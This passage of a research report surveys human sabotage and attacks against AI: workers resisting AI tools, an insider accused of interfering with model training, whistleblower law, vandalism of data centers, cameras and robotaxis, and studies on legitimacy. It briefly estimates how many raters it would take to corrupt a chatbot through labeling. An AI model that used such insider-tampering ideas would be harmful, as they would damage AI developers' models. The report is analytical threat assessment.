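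Other surveys produce very different numbers because they ask about different things. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey by Software Finder in which half of 1,005 American workers said they were actively resisting new AI tools. Fear of becoming replaceable was again a common reason, given by 45%. In the same survey, 13% admitted to pretending to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. This also misleads the company, but in the opposite direction from tampering with metrics, because a manager who sees the tool in constant use may conclude that it works and buy more of it.

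In August 2026, WalkMe, which sells software to help companies adopt new technology, published a survey of 2,037 American workers. Half said they had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*). Much of what looks like resistance may be people choosing the quicker method.

Lichtenberg suggests that falling relative pay may explain the hostility. He cites a study by the investment firm Apollo that found that after 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in the occupations that used AI most than in less exposed ones, with no significant effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter fell furthest behind, while the best-paid quarter showed no significant effect. This uneven wage growth would be a real grievance, but the study didn't examine sabotage. Lichtenberg also cites a literature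 review that found little evidence of wage decline in most datasets.

### When the work itself becomes training data

Some employers now ask staff to teach AI systems how to do their jobs, and the more thoroughly staff do this, the easier they are to replace. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, calls the resulting store of employees' expertise, which AI agents can use, a "company brain". He told Lichtenberg that it could let a manager shrink a team from ten people to three, and described helping to build it as "putting a sword on your neck".

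In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its American employees' work computers to record their activity (Roytburg, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, 2026). The software, called the Model Capability Initiative, logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in particular work applications and takes periodic screenshots. Meta wanted to use the recordings to train agents that operate computers, and did not ask employees to explain anything. An internal memo presented this as a way for employees to improve the models "simply by doing their daily work", according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026).

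Meta employees protested openly. On May 12, flyers denouncing the "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several American offices, and British staff were trying to form a union (The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026)). Protesters left the flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet paper dispensers. Meta was about to cut 10% of its workforce, as Allwork.Space's *Meta Employees Protest Mouse-Tracking Software Amid Growing Unrest* (2026) noted, so employees had good reason to wonder whose jobs the new agents would take.

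The flyers promoted a petition against the software. Its text, which forum user reasonableklout shared in *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, includes complaints that Meta announced the program to a limited group and that privacy reviews had not been completed. These complaints are about procedure, so higher pay wouldn't settle them. According to Slashdot's *Meta Employees Launch Protest Against Mouse-Tracking Tech At US Offices*, both the flyers and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act, the main American law on organising at work. The law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but not those who secretly spoil data.

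Meta scaled the program back after the backlash, if a one-line summary on the aggregator site FeedBagel is right. The summary has no details on the size of the cutback.

These reports describe flyers and signatures, and none mentions anyone feeding the software false activity. That would be awkward because the software records people's ordinary work. An engineer who clicked around at random would ruin her own output before she ruined a model, with layoffs only days away. Employees who have to write down what they know, by contrast, can describe the routine steps and leave out the tricks that make them valuable, and a manager who doesn't know the tricks won't miss them. Leaving them out is withholding if the employees say they are doing it, but closer to sabotage if they certify the instructions as complete.

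### An engineer with access

Technical staff can do more direct damage. The ByteDance intern described at the start is still the best-known example of an insider accused of sabotaging model training. The company said he had interfered with a research project but that its commercial products and large language models were unharmed. He reportedly denied responsibility.

The Beijing court's acceptance of the suit let the case go ahead but was not a finding that he had done anything. If ByteDance is right about his motive, he may have had a lot at stake, because access to computing resources can decide whether a researcher finishes a paper. In December 2024, weeks after the suit began, the NeurIPS conference gave one of its best-paper awards to work he had led at ByteDance. He was evidently a capable researcher, and the skills and access that make people useful to a research team can also help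 them disrupt it.

### The displaced worker and the disillusioned researcher

Veilleux-Lepage describes two kinds of insider who might turn to violence over AI. The first is a worker who has lost a job or status to automation. His grievance may be about money, or about the humiliation of watching a machine do something he took years to learn. He already has a pass to the building and knows its routines, so guards and fences that stop outsiders won't stop him. Police would probably treat his attack as ordinary workplace violence.

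The second is a researcher or developer who comes to believe she has helped build something catastrophically dangerous. Veilleux-Lepage calls this *moral injury*, the distress of having taken part in something one thinks is deeply wrong. Several senior people have resigned from leading AI companies over safety. But this profile is a forecast, since when he wrote in April 2026, he knew of no AI researcher or developer who had committed or planned political violence.

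He compares the disillusioned researcher to Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked American government secrets after losing faith in official channels, and gives two reasons why she might choose sabotage instead. A leaker assumes that an informed public will force a correction, but she thinks there isn't enough time for that. Snowden and Manning also exposed harm that was already happening and that others could recognise, while she fears a future disaster that nobody could reverse.

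The argument is coherent, but to accept it she must hold three uncommon beliefs at once: that disaster is close, that nobody will listen, and that stopping one company would help. The last is especially doubtful, since competitors would carry on and her employer would probably have copies of its model. Resigning and speaking publicly requires less sacrifice from her and may persuade others. Known dissenters have mostly done this so far.

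Poison Fountain may be the closest to an exception. If its members do work for major AI companies, their motive fits the second profile. Yet they targeted web crawlers and did not report using their access at work. Perhaps they feared losing their jobs or were less comfortable betraying colleagues than opposing an industry.

No one has alleged that AI displaced the ByteDance intern or that he had a moral objection to it. Quarrels over credit, promotion and computing time are common in laboratories, and an employer who watched only for angry ex-workers and worried safety researchers would miss them.

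### The Kimberly-Clark fire

Veilleux-Lepage's main comparison for the displaced worker is a fire with no stated connection to AI. On April 7, 2026, it destroyed a 1.2-million-square-foot warehouse of Kimberly-Clark paper products in Ontario, California. Federal prosecutors accused a 29-year-old employee of setting it and put the damage at about $500 million, according to the Justice Department's *Inland Empire Man Federally Charged with Deliberately Setting Fires*. The San Bernardino County District Attorney's Office (2026) filed its own charges, including one count of aggravated arson and six of arson of a structure. ABC7's *Suspect in Ontario warehouse fire pleads not guilty to arson charges* reports that the employee pleaded not guilty.

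The alleged motive was pay. Prosecutors said he filmed himself setting fire to paper goods and complained that the company didn't pay workers enough to live on (Good Morning America). He also allegedly called a 1% figure "a fucking joke" in a text to a co-worker and compared his actions to the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, saying many people would understand (Veilleux-Lepage).

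The accused did not invoke AI, and Veilleux-Lepage accepts that this isn't strictly an AI case. He uses it because warehouse work is highly exposed to automation and the man acted on a local grievance against a target he could reach. He thinks the missing element is ideological. A similar worker who had spent time in online communities that blame AI for low wages might explain the same act as resistance to AI.

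That may happen, but the fire is weak evidence for it, because people burned down their workplaces over pay long before they could blame AI. It is better evidence of how much one person with access can destroy. If prosecutors are right, the damage one man did in a morning exceeded Mas's minimum estimate for the whole dispute at Caterpillar. It took 175 firefighters from 14 agencies to fight the fire, though nobody was hurt.

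The accused worked for a logistics contractor, NFI Industries, but the goods belonged to Kimberly-Clark. Subcontracting can make it debatable who is to blame for low pay. AI companies also rely heavily on contractors, so they could become targets for people they have never employed.

### Three reasons to leak

Leaking doesn't change how the system works. Companies still often call all leakers insider threats, although people leak for at least three different reasons.

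Some employees steal information for money or a new career. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers while building ties with technology companies in China. A thief with this motive wants the information to stay valuable, so he has no reason to publish it or damage the system it describes.

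Others want to expose wrongdoing. They may not need to publish anything, since a regulator can act on a confidential report. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns and to promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

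A third group wants to stop a project, whether or not it is illegal. They need publicity, because their plan depends on customers, colleagues or voters being angry enough to make the company drop the project.

On August 6, 2025, for example, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that Israel's surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The journalists drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company and in Israeli intelligence. Microsoft had said in May that its own review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it ordered a new investigation, led by an outside law firm.

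A group of current and former employees called No Azure for Apartheid had been campaigning against the contracts since 2024. In late August some of them occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired several employees over the protests. On September 25, Smith announced that the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft had cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from certain cloud storage and AI services.

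That was seven weeks after the report. More than a year of open protest had not produced any comparable concession. The campaign probably still mattered, because it kept the subject in the news and made it harder for Microsoft to wait for the story to fade. But the documents gave the company a specific accusation to check. The anonymous sources may have had different motives, and some may not have wanted this outcome.

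The leak ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but probably not the surveillance itself, since Unit 8200 had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the article. Microsoft also continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

### Who the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect only some of these people. The most relevant are California's SB 53, the European Union's whistleblower directive, and a bill introduced in the US Congress.

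| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (effective January 2026) | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
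| EU directive (extended to the AI Act from August 2026) | Employees, contractors and former staff, among others | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | The organisation or a regulator, and the public in some circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (introduced May 2025) | Employees and independent contractors | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress, or a person in charge at the company |

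SB 53 sets a high threshold. It defines a *frontier developer* as a company that trains the very largest models, and a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer outside the safety team gets none of these protections, though other California law protects employees in general who report illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't cover labelers who work as independent contractors.

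The EU directive covers more kinds of worker, and it gives someone who reports a real breach out of spite the same protection as someone who reports it from conscience. That is sensible, because an angry employee can still be right. People who go to the press keep their protection if they first reported the problem and got no adequate response in time, or if they reasonably believed there was an imminent danger to the public. The directive does not protect people who expose harmful but legal conduct.

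The American bill would go further there by letting employees report a serious danger even if no law forbade it. It would also stop employers from making people sign these rights away.

Probably none of the three would have protected a Microsoft employee who gave documents to the Guardian. Storing phone calls isn't a catastrophic risk from a frontier model, and neither SB 53 nor the American bill lists journalists among the people an employee can tell. The recordings were reportedly in the Netherlands, so the EU directive might have helped if storing them broke European privacy law, but the employee would also have had to meet the directive's conditions for going public.

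### Does safe disclosure replace sabotage?

People who favour these laws sometimes argue that employees who can speak out safely have less reason to do damage. This is plausible for employees who want to change what a company does, because they can explain what they want changed in a report or a leak, but not through secret sabotage. Anyone who hopes to be a credible witness also has a strong reason not to tamper with the evidence or commit a crime first.

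The argument for reporting channels is less convincing for the researcher Veilleux-Lepage imagines, who has already decided that no institution will act in time. A channel would help only if she found it before she reached that conclusion and saw it work for somebody else. An ignored report would probably make things worse by confirming what she already suspected.

Nobody has shown that disclosure laws reduce sabotage, and showing it would be very hard. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a company of 10,000 people has one act of sabotage in a typical year, and that good protection halves the rate. To have a reasonable chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to follow about 45 such companies with protection and 45 without it for a year. There aren't nearly that many frontier developers. Researchers could more easily track how many employees use the new channels,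 how often the company fixes the problems they report, and whether those employees later leave or go to the press.

Many grievances are also outside the scope of these laws. An office worker who fears replacement or a researcher who wants a bigger share of the processors usually has no crime or danger to report. The man accused of burning the Kimberly-Clark warehouse was allegedly angry about low pay, which can be legal. Such people need someone with the power to change their pay or prospects. A union or a manager willing to negotiate might provide that, but a whistleblower hotline doesn't handle these complaints.

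## Why are AI buildings, vehicles and cameras being attacked?

Outsiders can rarely reach an AI company's code, but they can reach its data centers, offices, cars and roadside cameras. The people involved in attacks on these targets seem to want quite different things, although news reports often treat the attacks as one backlash against AI. Some residents object to a data center near their homes. Other people resent a machine that watches them or takes up space on their street. A few militants want to bring down industrial society or the state, and have added AI to their list of targets. Moving a project elsewhere might satisfy the residents, but not the militants.

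### A shooting in Indianapolis and 75 disrupted projects

The most serious attack linked to a local dispute is the shooting on April 6, 2026, at the home of Ron Gibson, the Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center in his district. His child was in the house, but nobody was hurt. Police called it "an isolated, targeted incident", according to CBS News, and the FBI joined the investigation. The bullet holes and the note reading "No Data Centers" are well documented. In May, *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) from ACLED, which records protests and political violence, still described the perpetrator as unidentified. Nobody has publicly established who fired or whether that person lived nearby, so the attacker may not have been a local resident.

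Protect Martindale Brightwood, a neighbourhood group formed to oppose the data center, condemned the shooting and said it would not let violence "define this movement", Mirror Indy (2026) reported.

Other officials have received threats. In May the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a contested data center was under construction, announced her resignation, citing death threats, according to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, September 2026) described threats against local officials around the country and arrests of residents at public meetings.

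The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, searched posts about data centers, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. It found hundreds that used threatening language, a small fraction of the opposition. Most direct threats of violence concerned buildings rather than people, and many of the vaguer ones were probably made with no intent to act. But a search of public posts would miss letters and phone calls to officials' homes, so it may undercount the threats that frighten people most.

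Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to turn to local officials as technology executives improve their security. Councillors have no bodyguards, and their votes allow distant companies to build nearby. The idea is reasonable, but the Indianapolis shooting is poor evidence for it because it happened four days before the attack on Sam Altman's home. If the note is genuine, the shooter probably targeted Gibson because of Gibson's own decision, not as a substitute for someone better protected.

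Lawful opposition has had far more effect than violence. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. It also counts 833 active opposition groups in 49 states, more than twice as many as at the end of 2025.

The $130 billion includes the full value of projects that were only delayed, some of which may have had other problems, such as a shortage of power, so it doesn't measure damage. Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* reports that Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a firm that does AI research and tests AI systems for weaknesses. It also sells the detailed version of its findings, so it benefits when people take the subject seriously. But even if opposition stopped only a tenth of that investment, the total would be $13 billion,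 many times the cost of any attack described below.

ACLED recorded close to 75 demonstrations against data centers from January to April. More than 40% of them, or roughly 30, took place in April, making up about 4% of the 789 demonstrations of all kinds it recorded in the United States that month. Much of the opposition happens outside demonstrations, in elections and state government. In Festus, Missouri, a town of 12,000, voters removed all four incumbent council members after the council approved a data center. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data center construction, but the governor vetoed it. By July, New York had imposed a moratorium on the largest centers.

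### Cameras that read license plates

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells roadside cameras to more than 5,000 American law enforcement agencies. Its AI reads the plate of each passing car and records details such as make, model and colour, so the police can look up where a car has been. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told ABC News that such companies also let police run algorithms to decide whether someone's movements are suspicious (Zahn, 2026, *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse*).

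People had vandalised Flock cameras in at least 36 states by August 2026, according to a review of local news in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026). There is no reliable national count of vandalised cameras. *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* (404 Media) put the total at "a few dozen" incidents, but Houston alone had more. Police records obtained for *Houston sees spike in Flock camera vandalism* (ABC13, 2026) show 38 vandalised cameras there by July 28 and 74 by August 28, so almost half of the year's damage up to then came in one month.

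Estimates of the cost of replacing a damaged Flock camera vary by a factor of ten. Flock charges between $350 and $800 if the camera has no protection plan. Police in Rutherfordton, North Carolina, put the cost at $3,500 (WSOC-TV, *Flock cameras vandalized in Carolinas; replacement cost $3,500 each*, 2026). The loss of eight cameras in Winona, Minnesota, came to $24,000, or $3,000 each (Roepel, *This Town Had $24,000 Worth Of Flock Cameras Disappear Overnight*, 2026). If all 74 of Houston's cameras needed replacing, the bill would be between $26,000 and $259,000. Even the higher figure is small next to the roughly $4.6 million Houston has paid Flock since 2022. It isn't clear who would pay the bill, because the mayor wasn't certain whether the city had insurance.

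The privacy complaint has a factual basis. In August authorities in Kentucky arrested a police officer and alleged he had used the cameras to track his former girlfriend more than 2,000 times. Some officers elsewhere have searched the data for immigration enforcement without their local government's consent. The system also makes mistakes. In 2024 a California police department reviewed its Flock alerts and found misread plates in 71% of them.

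Much less is known about the people who damage the cameras, since those who talk to reporters are mostly lawful campaigners. Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, told Anderson, "I don't want to pay to be surveilled." A few times a week he stands by the road and openly holds a sign in front of a camera without breaking anything, which is closer to picketing than to sabotage. Kora Fortun, a Houston organiser who doesn't condone vandalism, told ABC13 that people are fed up because those in power aren't responding to them. She may be right, but she isn't a neutral source, since she is campaigning to have the contracts cancelled.

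Imitation probably explains the sudden increase better than any new grievance. Will Freeman runs DeFlock, a public map of the cameras that has become a focus for the opposition. He told 404 Media that vandalism "wasn't much of a thing until like a month ago", and blamed social media users who had nothing to do with his project. Police intelligence bulletins had linked DeFlock to the destruction, but Freeman says it has never called for any. One bulletin also reported that a neo-Nazi group had tried to exploit the existing opposition by recruiting people to sabotage the cameras, though the effort fizzled out and there is no sign that its members damaged any.

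DeFlock says that at least 100 cities have switched off their cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar firms. Freeman told 404 Media in August that lawful campaigning had brought about more than 100 cancellations over nearly two years. If he is also right about when the vandalism increased sharply, the vandalism can't have caused most of those cancellations. Its effect since then is harder to isolate, because ACLED recorded more than twice as many anti-Flock protests in August as in any earlier month. Flock cut its default data retention period from 30 days to seven that same month.

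Some towns may have needed little persuading to give up their cameras, like the farmers of 1830 who gave up threshing machines they had never much wanted. The council of Manvel, near Houston, voted unanimously in September to end its camera contract, and one member said he had seen no evidence that the cameras benefited the city. But Conroe, also near Houston, voted that same week to keep paying for its cameras, and its police chief said he had seen no misuse in seven years.

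A similar campaign against cameras in London was about money. The city's Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) charges drivers of older, more polluting vehicles £12.50 a day. When the mayor extended it to the whole of London in August 2023, opponents damaged or stole hundreds of the cameras that enforce it. These cameras use AI only in a narrow sense. Software reads the number plate and checks it against a list of vehicles, but an ordinary regulation sets who pays. Drivers who hate the charge would hate it just as much if a person wrote the numbers down, so it would be a mistake to count the London attacks as opposition to AI. Some of Flock's critics do object to the AI itself, because it can search and analyse far more journeys than any police officer could.

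### Driverless cars

Waymo's cars depend on AI much more than either kind of camera does. They drive without anyone at the wheel. Fortune (2026) explains that they use AI models to interpret what their cameras, radar and lidar (lasers that measure distance) detect. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 11 large American cities.

The most expensive attacks happened in Los Angeles in June 2025, when people burned several Waymo cars during protests against immigration raids. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts put the price of each car at $150,000 to $200,000, but that it wasn't clear whether the protesters had singled the cars out. Adam Millard-Ball, a transport researcher at UCLA, said people attack these cars as symbols of urban inequality and of big technology companies, "not because they're autonomous cars" (NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during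 the L.A. protests*). People also damaged rental scooters, which fits his explanation because the scooters aren't autonomous.

Other cases have no clear political motive. The San Francisco District Attorney accused one man of yelling incoherently and then stamping on a Waymo's windshield in August 2025 while a passenger was inside. In Denver, police suspect one man of egging Waymo's cars about 30 times since the service began there in September 2026. His reasons are unknown, and Stumpf reported on December 3, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, that the police weren't sure they could charge him. Nobody appears to have publicly linked any of these attacks to drivers who have lost fares to Waymo, though those drivers have an obvious grievance.

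A few people may be responsible for a large share of the incidents. In 2024, prosecutors charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism for allegedly slashing Waymo tires in San Francisco over three days (OECD, *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism*, 2024). Police in Virginia accuse an Air Force engineer of damaging 13 Flock cameras over six months in 2025 (Williams, *Air Force Engineer Charged In Alleged Flock Camera Destruction Spree*, 2026). If the police and prosecutors are right about these two men and the one in Denver, three people account for about 60 incidents. A rise in vandalism could therefore mean that many more people are angry, or that one angry person is committing more of it.

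An attack on an occupied car is also an attack on the people inside. In May 2026, men smashed the windows of a Waymo and climbed on it with a passenger in it. According to the AI Incident Database, the car stayed where it was, remote staff declined the passenger's request to move it, and he feared he would be killed. The attackers' motive is unclear. Some activists prefer "coning", or stopping the cars with traffic cones. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) calls this an established protest tactic. Coning may annoy passengers but shouldn't normally injure them.

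### Meudon, Berlin and Montreal

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, describes a very different kind of attacker, who sees technology as a single "mega-machine" that threatens humanity and nature and must be eradicated. People with this outlook include anarchists, radical environmentalists and some on the far right. They consider some technologies more harmful than others, and AI has become a favourite symbol of the whole system.

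In November 2025 someone set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at a data center in Meudon, near Paris, owned by the American company Equinix. Lubrano (2026) reports in *War Against Technology* that an anarchist cell claimed responsibility. The cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, saying the company works with developers of AI weapons and surveillance for use in Gaza and at borders. Lubrano treats the claim of responsibility as genuine, but he mentions no arrests and gives no estimate of the damage.

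The attack in Berlin in January 2026 affected far more people, because damage to power cables cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network that has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, claimed responsibility and said it was targeting the fossil fuel industry and energy-intensive AI data centers. Who its members are and exactly what part they played remain unproven. The effect on AI is much less clear than the effect on households. The network's best-known earlier attack, in 2024, stopped production at Tesla's factory in Grünheide, near Berlin, for several days. Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros.

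Responsibility for the Montreal vandalism is even less certain. In September 2026, people smashed the windows of a building belonging to Mila, Quebec's AI research institute, and sprayed graffiti that included "burn the data centers". They also damaged the nearby offices of an AI company. Police said about ten people seemed to have taken part. They questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene but released her without conditions, according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026). The word "ransack" overstates the damage Wilkins describes. The size of the group and the slogan suggest a planned political attack, but the vandals could have been anarchists, environmentalists or people with some other complaint about AI.

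Militants also differ in how much harm they are willing to do. In July, Dutch members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion pelted a Microsoft data center, citing its electricity use and the undemocratic power of a few very rich people. Those complaints overlap with the Vulkangruppe's, but the Dutch activists did not cut power to people's homes.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The Texan accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house in April 2026 doesn't closely resemble any of these people. He feared that AI would kill everyone. Local data center construction wasn't his stated concern, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he wanted to abolish technology in general. The Soufan Center traced his online history from an interest in AI safety to a fear of extinction, and then to praise for martyrdom. He had joined a group that wants to pause AI development and posted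 regularly on its server. The group has since distanced itself from the attack.

He was reportedly carrying kerosene and a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses. In a document quoted by Lubrano, he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example". Lubrano connects this to "propaganda of the deed", an old anarchist term for violence meant to inspire imitators. Some people applauded online, though far fewer than after the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson.

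Federal prosecutors have charged him, but the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* notes that the accusations remain unproven. If they are true, his fear of extinction explains his target but not his method. Many people share that fear, including most members of the group he joined, and they hold meetings rather than carry out attacks.

### Similar targets without a common plan

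Lubrano finds no coordinated international campaign behind the recent attacks. Lone individuals or small, separate cells carried out most of them, and the attacks share a "convergence towards similar targets". He does see some coordination in the attacks on Tesla. In 2025 anarchist blogs circulated a call to burn the company's cars, and attacks on dealerships followed in cities including Toulouse, Rome and Berlin. Lawful protests against Elon Musk's role in the US government took place at the same time, which made it harder to tell the protests and the attacks apart.

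People with no contact with each other could easily choose the same targets, especially if Veilleux-Lepage is right that anger about AI shifts to whatever is visible. For example, a resident who hates a data center for its noise and an anarchist who hates it for its military customers might both target it.

Some of the convergence may come from how researchers select cases. A list of attacks on technology will show attackers choosing technology. Lubrano's list includes the Indianapolis shooting, although nobody knows who did it, and fires in April 2026 at electrical sites in France whose apparent target was the arms industry. To show that attackers are converging on AI, a researcher would need to start with all politically motivated sabotage and check whether AI's share of it is growing.

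That isn't possible yet because, according to Lubrano, no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists. Existing databases file many of these attacks under headings such as "left-wing" or "radical environmentalist". Researchers have often classed even the Unabomber, who killed three people in a campaign against modern technology, as an environmentalist. Lubrano wants researchers to recode the old cases.

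The gap also weakens his conclusion, in both *War Against Technology* and *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026), that the violence is escalating. Several serious attacks occurred within a few months, but without a count for earlier years it is hard to tell whether attacks have become more common or just received more attention after the attack on Altman's home. One violent network he describes, the Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, claimed 48 attacks in Central and South America from 2011 onwards but seems to have become less active. A new database would also have to allow for attackers with unknown motives, who for now include the Indianapolis shooter and most of the people who damaged Houston's 74 cameras.

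## Do legitimacy and benefit-sharing reduce the threat?

Fairer treatment probably makes sabotage less likely, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on attacks against AI systems. The evidence comes from workplaces, policing, mining and energy projects, and it is stronger for fair procedures and kept promises than for payments. None of the three does much to reduce the threat from people who think AI is immoral or will kill everyone.

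### Motive and access

A well-treated engineer can edit the same code as an angry one, so fair treatment rarely removes a point of access. It may change how many people want to use one, how many others help them and how many report them. For insiders, a simple model combines these:

expected attacks per year = N × w × a × (1 − r)

N is the number of insiders, w is the share who want to attack in a given year, and a is the share of those who can reach something worth attacking. r is the chance that a colleague reports such a person or talks them out of it first. A colleague can also raise a by lending someone a password.

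Suppose a company has 10,000 insiders and 1 in 2,000 wants to attack, which makes five people. If 40% of them have the access they need, that leaves two, and if colleagues stop half of those, one attack goes ahead. Each insider's yearly chance of carrying out an attack is then 1 in 10,000. If insiders act independently, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

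If each insider's chance were 1 in 100,000, the result would be about 10%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a company might gain without restricting anyone's access. If fairer treatment halved the number of people who wanted to attack, and colleagues stopped three-quarters of those who remained instead of half, the chance of at least one attack would fall from 63% to 22%. To get the same result by restricting access alone, the company would have to cut a from 40% to 10%, which could stop many people from doing their jobs.

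Some attacks need a group. By the earlier estimate, corrupting a chatbot through a workforce the size of Google's would take about 70 raters. Suppose an attack needs 50 of the 10,000 insiders, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least 50 are willing in the same year is less than 1 in 10^64.

But people who work for the same company tend to get angry at the same time. Suppose that in one year out of a hundred the company does something that enrages everyone, such as docking all its labelers' pay without explanation, and that each person's chance of being willing then rises to 1 in 100. About 100 people would be willing, so 50 would almost certainly be available. This raises the yearly risk of having enough people for the attack to about 1%, even though an insider's average chance of being willing only doubles,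 to about 1 in 5,000.

Willing people may still fail to find or trust one another, so the risk of an actual attack would be lower. But angry labelers who all start clicking at random don't need to meet. If better handling of the bad news kept each person's chance of being willing at 1 in 1,000, only about ten people would be, and a 50-person attack would again be practically impossible. A company's behaviour on the day it announces a pay cut may therefore matter more than its popularity the rest of the year. This fits what Greenberg found when two factories explained the same cut differently.

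### Why people follow rules when nobody is watching

The psychologist Tom Tyler has done the most influential research on why people obey the law. In 1984 he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He concluded that people obey the law largely because they think the authorities have a right to make it, and that they judge this mainly by whether the authorities act fairly.

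Tyler later applied the idea to employers in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (2005), which compared two ways to get staff to follow rules. An employer can watch people and punish them, or rely on their belief that its rules are legitimate and match their own values. In two surveys, one of corporate bankers and one of employees from many American industries, employees' values predicted rule-following better than the threat of punishment did. Incentives at work accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in behaviour.

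Tyler also asked whether employees followed rules when no one was checking. Labelers and engineers are in this position when nobody reviews their answers or code. He found that belief in the employer's legitimacy strongly influenced this behavior too. Surveillance, by contrast, works only where the company can observe employees, and he warns that they will take it as a sign that the company doesn't trust them.

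The surveys can't show whether employees thought the company was unfair before they started breaking rules. An employee who already pads his expenses has a reason to tell a researcher that the company is unfair. The rule-breaking also included taking office supplies and false sick days, which are far less serious than corrupting a model. A decade later, Tyler (2015) described the evidence on law enforcement a little more cautiously, writing that legitimacy shapes compliance "as well as or better than" the risk of punishment.

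In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), the criminologists Nagin and Telep argued that researchers still hadn't plausibly shown that fair treatment by the police makes people more law-abiding. They especially doubted that it reduces crimes nearly everyone considers wrong, such as violence and theft. By their reasoning, fair treatment might do more to prevent careless data labeling, which many people would excuse, than to prevent arson. They still thought the police should treat people fairly as an end in itself.

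*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomized trial on 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half the streets got officers with 40 hours of training in listening to people, being neutral and showing respect, while the rest got officers who had learned only standard tactics. Observers who rode along without knowing which officers had the training found the trained officers more respectful. Over nine months, the trained officers made fewer arrests and there was less crime on their streets.

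This trial is much better evidence of cause than a survey. But it included only 14 trained officers, who did only about half to three-fifths of the policing on their streets. The effect of fair treatment may be larger than the trial measured, or a few unusually good officers may have produced the result.

It is also unclear whether fair treatment works by increasing legitimacy. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* cites a review of police training in which people who dealt with officers in the fair-treatment groups had 1.62 times the odds of complying and cooperating. If half of people would normally cooperate, that would raise the share to about 62%. The review found no significant effect on whether people saw the police as legitimate, but that estimate was almost as large, at 1.58, and came from only seven evaluations, so the data were probably too limited to show whether there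 was an effect.

Fair treatment may also affect r, the chance that someone speaks up. In *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing*, Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq found that Muslim Americans who thought the police acted fairly said they were more willing to help them and alert them to terrorism risks. The study measured willingness rather than actual tips, but it makes sense that people are more likely to name a suspect if they think the organisation will treat that person decently.

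These findings apply most directly to employees and labelers, who have agreed to follow a company's rules. A resident near a data center has made no such agreement, so for her legitimacy means something weaker, perhaps only that the company obtained its permission honestly.

### What mines pay for angry neighbours

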